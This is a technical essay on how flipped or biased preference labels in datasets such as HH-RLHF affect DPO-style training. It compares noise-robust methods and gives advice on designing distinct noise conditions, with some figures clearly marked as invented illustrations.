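Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, ran the closest test on text. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia on HH-RLHF with up to 40% of the labels flipped. In one condition they flipped pairs at random, and in the other they chose pairs by length to create a bias towards shorter responses.

They compared DPO with Dr. DPO, a variant meant to withstand noisy labels, and with their own method, GAPO. GAPO slightly changes the model's weights in the direction that shrinks the gaps in the current batch of pairs. If a pair's gap shrinks a lot, GAPO gives the pair less influence on training. The table shows how often each trained model ranked test pairs correctly:

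| Flip rate | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length lowered DPO's score by 11.6 percentage points, while flipping 10% at random lowered it by 1 point. Even flipping 40% at random lowered it less than flipping 10% by length. Dr. DPO beat DPO at every random flip rate, but it scored 44.9%, worse than guessing, when 40% of the labels were flipped by length.

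Suppose the longer response won in 55% of the original pairs, an invented but plausible figure for HH-RLHF. If 40% of all labels are flipped, and all the flips fall on those pairs, the longer response wins in only 15% of the data. A model can then fit 85% of the labels by always preferring the shorter response. On clean test pairs, that model would be right 45% of the time, which is about what Dr. DPO scored. With 40% random flips, the longer response would still win 51% of the pairs, so length would barely predict the label.

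A method that discounts surprising labels can make things worse here. Once most labels favor short responses, the labels that still favor long ones look surprising, even though they are correct. This may have happened to Dr. DPO, though the accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

Cho and colleagues call the result a "shorter is better" bias, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives the exact rule for choosing which pairs to flip, so nobody can reproduce the condition. They could have flipped random pairs among those with a longer winner, or started with the largest length differences. The second rule would mostly flip pairs like the padded egg answer and leave alone those that differ by a few words.

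They also report no spread over repeated runs for these tests. DPO did better with 20% of the labels flipped by length than with 10%, which suggests that differences of two or three points may not mean much. For DPO, the drop from random to length-based flips is much larger than two or three points, at least at 10% and 20%. That drop shows the effect of teaching a model a length bias, but it doesn't show whether flips on weak pairs are less harmful than flips on strong ones, because nobody measured the strength of the flipped pairs.

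GAPO lost less accuracy than Dr. DPO at the higher length-based flip rates, but at 40% it did no better than plain DPO. Cho and colleagues also checked how well GAPO's weights identify bad labels, but only on random flips, using 2,000 pairs with 20% of the labels flipped. After one pass through the data, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest fifth by weight had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% in the highest fifth. So a low weight is some evidence of a flipped label, but most of the pairs in the lowest fifth were labelled correctly.

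### Shrinking the gaps or changing what the model values

Luo and colleagues simulated preferences whose true strengths they knew. Each pair had several numerical features, and its true preference gap was a weighted sum of them. Every method had to recover the weights from labels, 10% to 40% of which were flipped. The flips were random in one condition, and in another they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference.

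The researchers measured the error in two ways. Relative error is the distance between the estimated and true weights, divided by the size of the true weights. The angle between the two sets of weights doesn't depend on their overall size, so it measures only whether the features are weighted in the right proportions.

| Method | Relative error, random flips | Angle, random flips | Relative error, feature-based flips | Angle, feature-based flips |
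|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.162 | 9° | 0.167 | 9° |
| DPO | 0.632 | 22° | 0.666 | 34° |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 22° | 0.556 | 34° |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 22° | 0.526 | 32° |

rDPO corrects the loss for an overall flip rate. Under random flips it cut DPO's relative error by about a third but left the angle unchanged. This makes sense, because random flips shrink all the estimated gaps and correcting for the overall rate stretches them again. It can't remove the extra sampling error that flips cause, which is probably why the angle stayed well above 9°.

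Feature-based flips also led the models to put weight on the wrong features. A correction that treats every pair alike can't fix that. A reward model trained on length-based flips would have the same problem, and widening the gaps between its scores would only make its preference for short answers look stronger.

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, estimates a reliability weight for each pair. A label keeps its full weight of 1 if the model's ranking matches it or contradicts it only mildly. A strong enough contradiction can lower the weight to 0, in which case the method treats the label as reversed. RW-DPO had the lowest relative error in both conditions, but it reduced the angle under feature-based flips by only about 1.5 degrees.

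It did much better when flips fell only on strong pairs, at flip rates of 5% and 10%, flagging 95% of the flipped labels and only 0.8% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO, another method that corrects pairs individually, caught 99% of the flipped labels but wrongly flagged 15% of the correct ones. Strong-pair flips do the most damage per label under Bradley–Terry, but they are also the easiest to find.

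### Why nobody can undo flips on close calls

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on detecting flips. Suppose a researcher knows a pair's true gap exactly and sees one label, which had an even chance of having been flipped. The lowest possible probability of misjudging whether it was flipped is:

1 / (1 + e^|gap|)

If the gap between two responses is 0.2, the worse one gets the vote 45% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. With a gap of 2.94, the rate falls to 5%. Better training can't lower these rates, because they already assume perfect knowledge of the gap. Even an honest annotator would often vote for the worse of two nearly equal responses.

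The limit becomes more restrictive at realistic flip rates. If 10% of labels are flipped and a label goes against the better response, the odds that it was flipped are:

(0.1 / 0.9) · e^gap

These odds exceed 1 only when the gap is larger than log 9, or about 2.2. For any weaker preference, the best guess is that the annotator made an honest choice, so a cleaning method that reverses such labels will corrupt more labels than it corrects.

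Finding every flip in a whole dataset is harder still, because the gaps have to grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs, which is 9.2 for 10,000 pairs. Real datasets contain many pairs with much smaller gaps, so perfect recovery from single labels isn't realistic. This result comes from a proof, and Luo and colleagues didn't include a condition with flips only on close calls in their simulations.

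The language-model experiment shows how much harder detection is outside a simulation. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with some labels flipped at random. A reward model then compared the Qwen model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two models did equally well.

| Method | 0% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
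|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO's win rate didn't fall as flips increased, even though its detector flagged only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO did about as well while spreading its corrections almost evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs. Both also beat DPO with no added flips, so finding the flipped labels can't fully explain their results. Some of the original labels may have been wrong, or putting less weight on pairs that the model contradicts may help for another reason.

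FA-DPO instead estimates how the flip probability depends on measured features. According to Luo and colleagues, its guarantee holds only if that flip model is correct. Suppose annotators choose carelessly when a response contains a bulleted list, but the flip model includes only length. Since lists often make responses longer, the method may attribute the errors to length and apply its correction to pairs that have no lists and no errors.

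### Noise in graded labels

When annotators record a degree of preference, noise can change how strong a preference looks without changing the winner. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models how such grades arise by dividing the range of possible reward gaps with thresholds learned from the data. The probability of a grade no higher than k is σ(t_k − s), where t_k is the kth threshold and s is the first response's reward minus the second's.

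With five grades and invented thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, a gap of 2 gives "much better" 27% of the time, "slightly better" 46% and a tie 22%. The remaining 5% of grades favor the worse response, including the 0.7% that are "much worse". If a tenth of the grades are replaced by one of the five at random, the share of "much worse" grades rises to 2.6%. Such random noise adds strong preferences for the worse response, which honest annotators would rarely produce.

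A systematic shift, by contrast, can leave the reward gaps correct. Suppose annotators always lean towards the response they see first, as if its reward were 1 higher. If the thresholds on the two sides can move independently, they can offset this completely by moving to −4, −2, 0 and 2. A standard Bradley–Terry model has only one boundary, fixed at zero, so it can't make this adjustment unless the researcher adds a constant for position.

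Thresholds can't absorb a shift that grows with the length difference. If each extra word makes a response seem better by b, the gap that annotators act on is:

[r(first) + b · length of first] − [r(second) + b · length of second]

This is still a difference between two scores, so a reward model can fit it perfectly by giving every response a bonus for length. The labels would look the same if the extra words really were worth b each. The researcher can't distinguish the two cases by collecting more pairs or finer grades, and needs other evidence, such as rewrites that change a response's length without changing what it says.

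## How can noise conditions be kept distinct from one another?

A researcher might want to know whether mistakes on strong pairs do more harm than a bias towards short answers. If she uses length difference to define both kinds of noise, she may flip many of the same pairs in both conditions.

In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, the chosen response is longer in 550. The dataset doesn't record preference strength, so for a "strong pairs" condition, a researcher flips the 200 pairs with the largest absolute length difference. Before the flip, the chosen response was longer in 130 of them and shorter in 70. For a "length bias" condition, she flips the 200 pairs with the largest length difference among those whose chosen response is longer.

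Those 130 pairs have the largest differences of all the pairs with a longer winner, so they are all in the length-bias condition too. A common measure of overlap divides the number of shared pairs by the number in at least one of the two sets. Here it is 130/270, or 0.48. Two random sets of 200 pairs would share about 40, for an overlap of 40/360, or 0.11.

Both conditions also teach the model to prefer shorter answers. The longer response wins 55% of the original pairs, 49% after the strong-pair flips and 35% after the length-bias flips. Suppose the strong-pair flips lower a model's accuracy by 4 points and the length-bias flips lower it by 8. The researcher may only have measured the effects of a smaller and a larger length bias, so she can't conclude that length bias is twice as harmful as mistakes on strong pairs.

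For two random sets with the same flip rate f, the overlap expected by chance is about f/(2 − f), which gives 0.05 at 10% and 0.25 at 40%. The measure can also be low when one set contains the other. If one condition flips 50 pairs and another flips those 50 and 400 more, the overlap is only 0.11, so it helps to report the number of shared pairs as well.

The same problem can arise with reward gaps. In the robot experiments by Li and colleagues, the weak-pair rule flips the labels of pairs whose predicted gap is close to zero. Their adversarial-noise rule flips the pairs where the reward model assigns the wrong label the highest probability. In those pairs, the model scores the better clip only slightly above the worse one, or below it. Both rules therefore rank pairs by the predicted gap, but only adversarial noise uses its sign.

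The effects of adversarial noise and weak-pair noise, each compared with random flips, had a correlation of 0.57, but the two weren't interchangeable. At a 30% flip rate on HalfCheetah, the average return was 408 with adversarial noise and 182 with weak-pair noise. Counting the pairs that both rules flipped would help show where the correlation came from.

### Confounding without shared pairs

Two conditions can be confounded even if they have no pairs in common. Suppose a researcher labels the 200 pairs with the largest absolute length difference as strong and the 200 with the smallest as weak. The sets don't overlap, but the researcher chose both by length difference, so length could also explain any difference between the trained models.

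Topic can cause the same problem. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) builds two kinds of noise from HH-RLHF to test a training method meant to resist several biases at once. For harmfulness noise, it flips the labels of random pairs from a subset about harmful requests. For length noise, it adds pairs with a much longer chosen response from a subset about helpfulness, apparently with their original labels. Each kind of noise is a tenth the size of the helpfulness subset.

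These sets share no pairs, but they differ in topic, length and whether the labels were flipped. They are suitable for comparing training methods on the same mixture, as the paper does, but would be a poor basis for deciding whether harmfulness noise or length noise does more damage.

A single condition can also bundle several kinds of noise. In simulated control tasks, *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies five perturbations to every comparison. It weights the moments of a clip unevenly, discards pairs in which both clips are poor, records close pairs as ties, draws the other labels at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and then flips some of them. Bundling suits the paper's aim of producing reward models that differ a lot from the true reward. But if an agent trained on these labels does badly, the result can't show which perturbation was responsible. Testing each perturbation alone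 would take five conditions, and testing every combination would take 32, including one with no noise.

### Why equal flip rates don't mean equal damage

Conditions that flip different pairs at the same rate may still add very different numbers of errors. Let p be the probability that a label names the better response. The expected number of errors on that pair is 1 − p before a flip and p after it, so the flip adds:

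p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This follows from the noisy-label equation in the previous section, with a flip probability of 1. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, base FA-DPO on the same equation. (This isn't the Xu team that weighted pairs by implicit gap and length.)

Two noise conditions with the same flip rate can add different numbers of errors, depending on the probability p that a label was correct before it was flipped. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, flipping 20% of the labels adds 20 errors on average if p is 0.55 and 180 if p is 0.95.

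The GPT-4 check in *Secrets of RLHF* gives a rough idea of these numbers for HH-RLHF. The last column below follows from the formula, if GPT-4's judgements are right:

| 500 validation pairs with | Labels GPT-4 agreed with | Errors added by flipping all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| The largest positive gaps | 95.6% | +456 |
| Gaps nearest zero | 54.4% | +44 |
| The most negative gaps | 16.4% | −336 |

A strong-pair rule therefore has to specify how to treat pairs with negative gaps. A researcher who ranks pairs by absolute gap could flip the top and bottom groups together. Because many of those 1,000 flips would correct labels that were already wrong, they would add a net 120 errors, hardly more than the 88 from a weak-pair condition that flips 1,000 pairs with gaps near zero.

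### Labels that were already wrong

Existing errors also reduce the damage from random flips. If a share e of the labels is wrong and a researcher flips a random share f, the new error rate is:

e + f(1 − 2e)

If 25% of the labels in a dataset are already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels raises the error rate to 35%, not 45%. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, 150 of the 200 flips introduce new errors and the other 50 correct existing ones.

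A figure of 25% is plausible for HH-RLHF but far from certain. *RLTHF* (2025) repeated the approach from *Secrets of RLHF* and found that a reward model contradicted 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Flipping those labels improved the results of DPO on both datasets, which suggests that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled. However, some of the contradicted labels may again reflect a minority taste.

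Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a software tool that flags labels likely to be wrong:

| Dataset | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% |

The HH-RLHF figure is probably too high. The number of samples is about twice the number of pairs in the dataset, and Pan and colleagues work with scores for single responses, so Cleanlab probably assessed each response separately. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one could then look mislabelled, even though the vote was correct. A flag also shows only that a model's prediction conflicts with the label, and it has the same weaknesses as a negative reward gap.

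Even so, the range of estimates matters for anyone adding noise. This table applies the formula to several levels of existing error:

| Existing error rate | After 10% random flips | After 20% | After 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 6% | 14.8% | 23.6% | 41.2% |
| 25% | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| 39% | 41.2% | 43.4% | 47.8% |
| 60% | 58% | 56% | 52% |

If 6% of the labels in UltraFeedback and 25% of those in HH-RLHF are already wrong, flipping 20% of labels adds 17.6 percentage points of error to UltraFeedback but only 10 to HH-RLHF. A model may therefore seem to tolerate noise better on HH-RLHF only because less error was added.

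The case in the last row also occurs in real data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human labels with the true reward in two robot datasets and finds that they conflict in 60% and 55% of pairs. Because p is below one half, 2p − 1 is negative, and random flips would on average reduce the number of errors relative to that reward. The people may have been judging something other than the programmed reward.

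Existing errors also make it harder to tell whether a method has found the added flips. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) trains a small network to give suspicious pairs less weight, and treats the original labels as clean. At a 20% flip rate on HH-RLHF, the average weight was 0.54 for unflipped pairs and 0.39 for flipped ones, a difference of 0.15. On TL;DR, the difference was 0.38.

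Suppose the network weights correct labels higher than incorrect ones by D on average, and flipping a label has no other effect on the weights. A share e of the unflipped labels is wrong and a share e of the flipped ones is right, so the measured difference between the two groups is D(1 − 2e). With the error rates from *RLTHF*, D would be about 0.30 on HH-RLHF and 0.64 on TL;DR. Existing errors could therefore halve the measured difference on HH-RLHF, but they don't explain most of the gap between the datasets.

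### Give each condition its own variable

No published procedure seems to exist for keeping noise conditions distinct. The design below is based on reasoning, except for the steps credited to a study.

The first step is to choose a different measured variable for each noise condition. The reward gap from held-out folds could measure preference strength, and the signed length difference could measure length bias. Since the reward gap also reflects length, the researcher should check it within length bands or use its residuals after regressing it on length.

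FA-DPO, by Xu and colleagues, similarly models flips using separate features for length, the language model's probabilities and the implicit reward gap, so length and strength each have their own coefficients. The features can still be correlated, since two of them come from the same model's probabilities. The length feature uses the absolute length difference and the average length of the two responses. These are the same whichever response won, so the feature can't represent a tendency to flip only pairs with a longer winner.

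*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* sets up uniform flips and gap-dependent flips as separate rules. Its labels record which of two preferences is stronger, and the probability of a correct label is:

σ((larger gap − smaller gap) / τ)

A larger τ means more noise. When the gaps differ by 1, raising τ from 1 to 2 raises the chance of a flipped label from 27% to 38%. When they differ by 3, the chance rises from 5% to 18%. So τ changes both the number of flips and how concentrated they are in close comparisons. To study where the flips occur, a researcher would have to adjust the rule to keep the flip rate constant.

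### Cross strength with length direction

Next, she can divide the dataset by strength and by whether the longer or the shorter response won. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 invented pairs are strong and 500 are weak. She builds four conditions by flipping 100 pairs from one cell at a time, then measures how much accuracy each condition loses:

| | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter |
|---|---|---|
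| Strong | 300 pairs, loses 8 points | 200 pairs, loses 5 points |
| Weak | 250 pairs, loses 3 points | 250 pairs, loses 1 point |

Strong-pair flips reduce performance by 5 points more than weak-pair flips when the chosen response is longer, and by 4 points more when it is shorter. The average effect of strength is 4.5 points. The effect of length direction, calculated the same way, is 2.5 points. A large difference between the 5 and the 4 would have meant that the effect of strength depended on which response was longer.

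If she can run only one strong-pair condition, she can flip 50 pairs from each of the strong cells. The longer response then still wins 55% of the pairs in the dataset. Flipping 200 pairs at random would lower that share to 53%, because about 110 of the flips would fall on pairs with a longer winner and about 90 on pairs with a shorter one.

The cells may still differ in other ways. In many strong HH-RLHF pairs with a shorter winner, the winner is probably a refusal, like the nine-word answer about tracking an ex-partner. Strong pairs with a longer winner may mostly come from ordinary requests for help. An apparent effect of length direction could then be an effect of refusals.

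### Match the flipped pairs

To reduce such differences, the researcher can match each strong pair she plans to flip with a weak pair that is on a similar topic and has about the same signed length difference, overall length and similarity. For HH-RLHF, she could at least match within the subsets that Qu and colleagues list, one about harmlessness and three about helpfulness.

She could match the chicken pair with another cooking pair whose responses differ by one word that hardly matters, such as "large" instead of "big". If she then flips the chicken pair in one condition and the matched pair in another, neither length nor similarity can explain much of the difference in damage.

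Some pairs won't have a match. For example, few weak pairs consist of a nine-word refusal and 300 words of harmful instructions. If a researcher drops every unmatched pair, her results apply only to the kinds of pairs that remain, so she should report how many she dropped and what they were like.

A researcher can check the matching by dividing the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation. If the average length differences are 12 and 18 words and the standard deviation is 60, the result is 0.1. Observational studies often treat groups as well balanced when the result is below 0.1. A strict cutoff would be a mistake, though, because even a small imbalance could matter if the model is very sensitive to length.

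### Match the flip rate or the damage?

The researcher also has to decide what to hold constant across conditions. To learn which kind of mistake does more harm each time it happens, she should flip the same number of pairs in each condition. To learn whether the location of errors matters when their number is the same, she should match the expected number of added errors across conditions.

In the invented dataset, suppose p is 0.95 for the strong pairs and 0.55 for the weak ones. Flipping 50 strong pairs adds 45 errors, the same number as flipping 450 weak pairs, but the flip rates are 5% and 45%. Flipping every weak pair would add 50 errors, so if a condition flips more than 55 strong pairs, flipping weak pairs can't add as many errors.

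A researcher with the budget can run both comparisons with three conditions: 50 strong flips, 50 weak flips and 450 weak flips. The first two have the same flip rate, and the first and third add the same number of errors.

All of this requires an estimate of p. She could fit reward gaps to a sample of human votes, or have judges check a few hundred pairs from each condition. Qu and colleagues did something similar to build a small set of clean pairs. They took 256 pairs from TL;DR, spread across its text categories, and 512 from HH-RLHF, and flipped a label only if three language models all considered it wrong. This rule protects correct labels but leaves some wrong ones in place, so using it to estimate p would probably give too high a value.

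The expected number of errors also doesn't measure how serious each error is. Under Bradley–Terry, flipping a pair with a gap of 2.94 adds 0.90 expected errors, and flipping one with a gap of 6.9 adds 0.998. These counts are almost the same, although the second flip lowers the log-likelihood by more than twice as much if the pair's original label was right. Matching the drop in log-likelihood would account for this, but that drop depends more heavily on the exact sizes of the gaps, which reward models often exaggerate.

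### Fix the flips before training

After choosing which pairs to flip, the researcher should save their identifiers. This list, called a flip mask, lets her train every method on the same corrupted data. Qu and colleagues use one fixed mask per flip rate for all methods, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) does the same by sharing a random seed.

Reusing masks makes small differences between methods easier to detect, because no method gets an easier set of flips. Luo and colleagues compared methods on the same simulated datasets with random flips. Their method's average error was only 0.004 lower than the closest rival's, but the average difference was at least 4.9 times its standard error.

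Both Qu and colleagues and *PLC-DPO* flip each pair independently with a set probability, so the actual number of flips varies. At a 20% flip rate, that number has a standard deviation of about 13 in a dataset of 1,000 pairs, or 1.3 percentage points. For Qu and colleagues' 152,124 HH-RLHF pairs, the standard deviation is only 0.1 points. With a small dataset, it's better to randomly draw an exact number of pairs to flip.

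Masks also prevent a simple programming error. If the researcher creates mixed noise by applying the original strong-pair flips and then the original length-bias flips, the 130 shared pairs flip twice and return to their original labels, leaving 140 flipped pairs instead of 270.

### Repeat with several seeds

One mask can't show how much the results depend on which pairs it contains. Qu and colleagues use a single seed, 42. At a 40% flip rate on HH-RLHF, their three best methods beat ordinary DPO in 41.38%, 40.63% and 39.88% of comparisons. With 800 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of prompts alone, and another mask could easily change the order.

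Luo and colleagues used three seeds for their language-model experiment. At a 30% flip rate, RW-DPO's win rate was 1.1 points above PLC-DPO's, but the standard deviations across seeds were 2.9 and 1.8 points. The difference is smaller than the spread for either method, so it doesn't show which is better. DPO's win rate was about 20 points below both.

A rule that always flips the 200 pairs with the largest gaps gives the same mask with every seed. To vary the mask, the researcher can flip a random subset of a larger pool. Luo and colleagues do this by drawing strong-pair flips from all pairs above a minimum gap. They flip at most about 40% of the eligible pairs, so most labels on strong pairs remain correct. Ideally, the researcher would vary the mask and the training seed separately to see which accounts for more of the spread.

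### Test on clean pairs with balanced lengths

The test labels should stay as clean as possible. Qu and colleagues add flips only to the training data, and Luo and colleagues score their simulations on 5,000 separate comparisons without flips. In HH-RLHF, however, unflipped test labels may still be wrong. If 25% of them are wrong at random, a model that picks the better response 90% of the time will score 70%, and one that picks it 80% of the time will score 65%, which halves the difference between them. New judgements for a smaller test set may be more useful than a large set of old labels.

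The test set should also contain equal numbers of longer and shorter winners, with similar length differences, so that always picking the shorter response scores the same as guessing.

Average accuracy on a balanced test set can hide a length bias. Suppose a model trained with random flips is right on 60% of pairs with a longer winner and 60% of pairs with a shorter one, while a model trained with length-biased flips is right on 45% and 75%. Both average 60%, so the researcher should report accuracy on the two halves separately. She can do the same for strong and weak test pairs.

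### What to report for each condition

This table describes three conditions for the invented dataset. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the two responses, and all the averages describe the flipped pairs before the flips:

| | Random | Strong pairs | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 200 pairs drawn from the whole dataset | 100 drawn from each of the two strong cells | 100 strong and 100 weak pairs, all with a longer winner |
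| Flip rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected added errors | 100 | 180 | 100 |
| Pairs shared with random (overlap) | – | 40 (0.11) | 40 (0.11) |
| Pairs shared with strong pairs (overlap) | 40 (0.11) | – | 33 (0.09) |
| Mean signed length difference, in words | +5 | 0 | +45 |
| Mean absolute length difference, in words | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Mean similarity | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Mean reward gap | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

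The conditions are operationally distinct because the strong-pair condition differs from random flips mainly in its reward gap, and the length-bias condition differs from them mainly in its signed length difference. But the table also shows that the strong-pair flips add 80 more errors than the others, so a larger drop in accuracy would not by itself show that each strong-pair error does more harm.

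Both length rows are necessary because the signed average would be zero if half of the strong pairs had a difference of +200 words and the other half −200. A histogram would be better still. Reporting the exact rule, the unit of length, the model that supplied the gaps and the flip masks would also help.

### When two conditions can't be separated

Sometimes the data don't contain the pairs that a crossed design needs. In *JudgmentBench*, for example, the cell for pairs whose better output is shorter would be almost empty. Matching can also fail if it leaves only a few dozen pairs.

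The researcher can then either merge the conditions and study them as one kind of noise, or rename them after the variables she used. In the original example, "strong pairs" would become "largest length differences" and "length bias" would become "largest length differences among longer winners". She could still compare them as two levels of noise that favors short answers, since one reduces the number of longer winners by 60 and the other by 200, but she couldn't use them to compare the effects of strength and length.

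Two noise conditions that flip different kinds of pairs are worth keeping separate even when their results are similar, because the results may differ on other data. In some simulations, Luo and colleagues flipped pairs according to an irrelevant feature, built to be orthogonal to the true preference. When the features had a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution, these flips affected the methods in much the same way as random flips. When the features were skewed, the same flipping rule also made DPO put weight on the wrong features.
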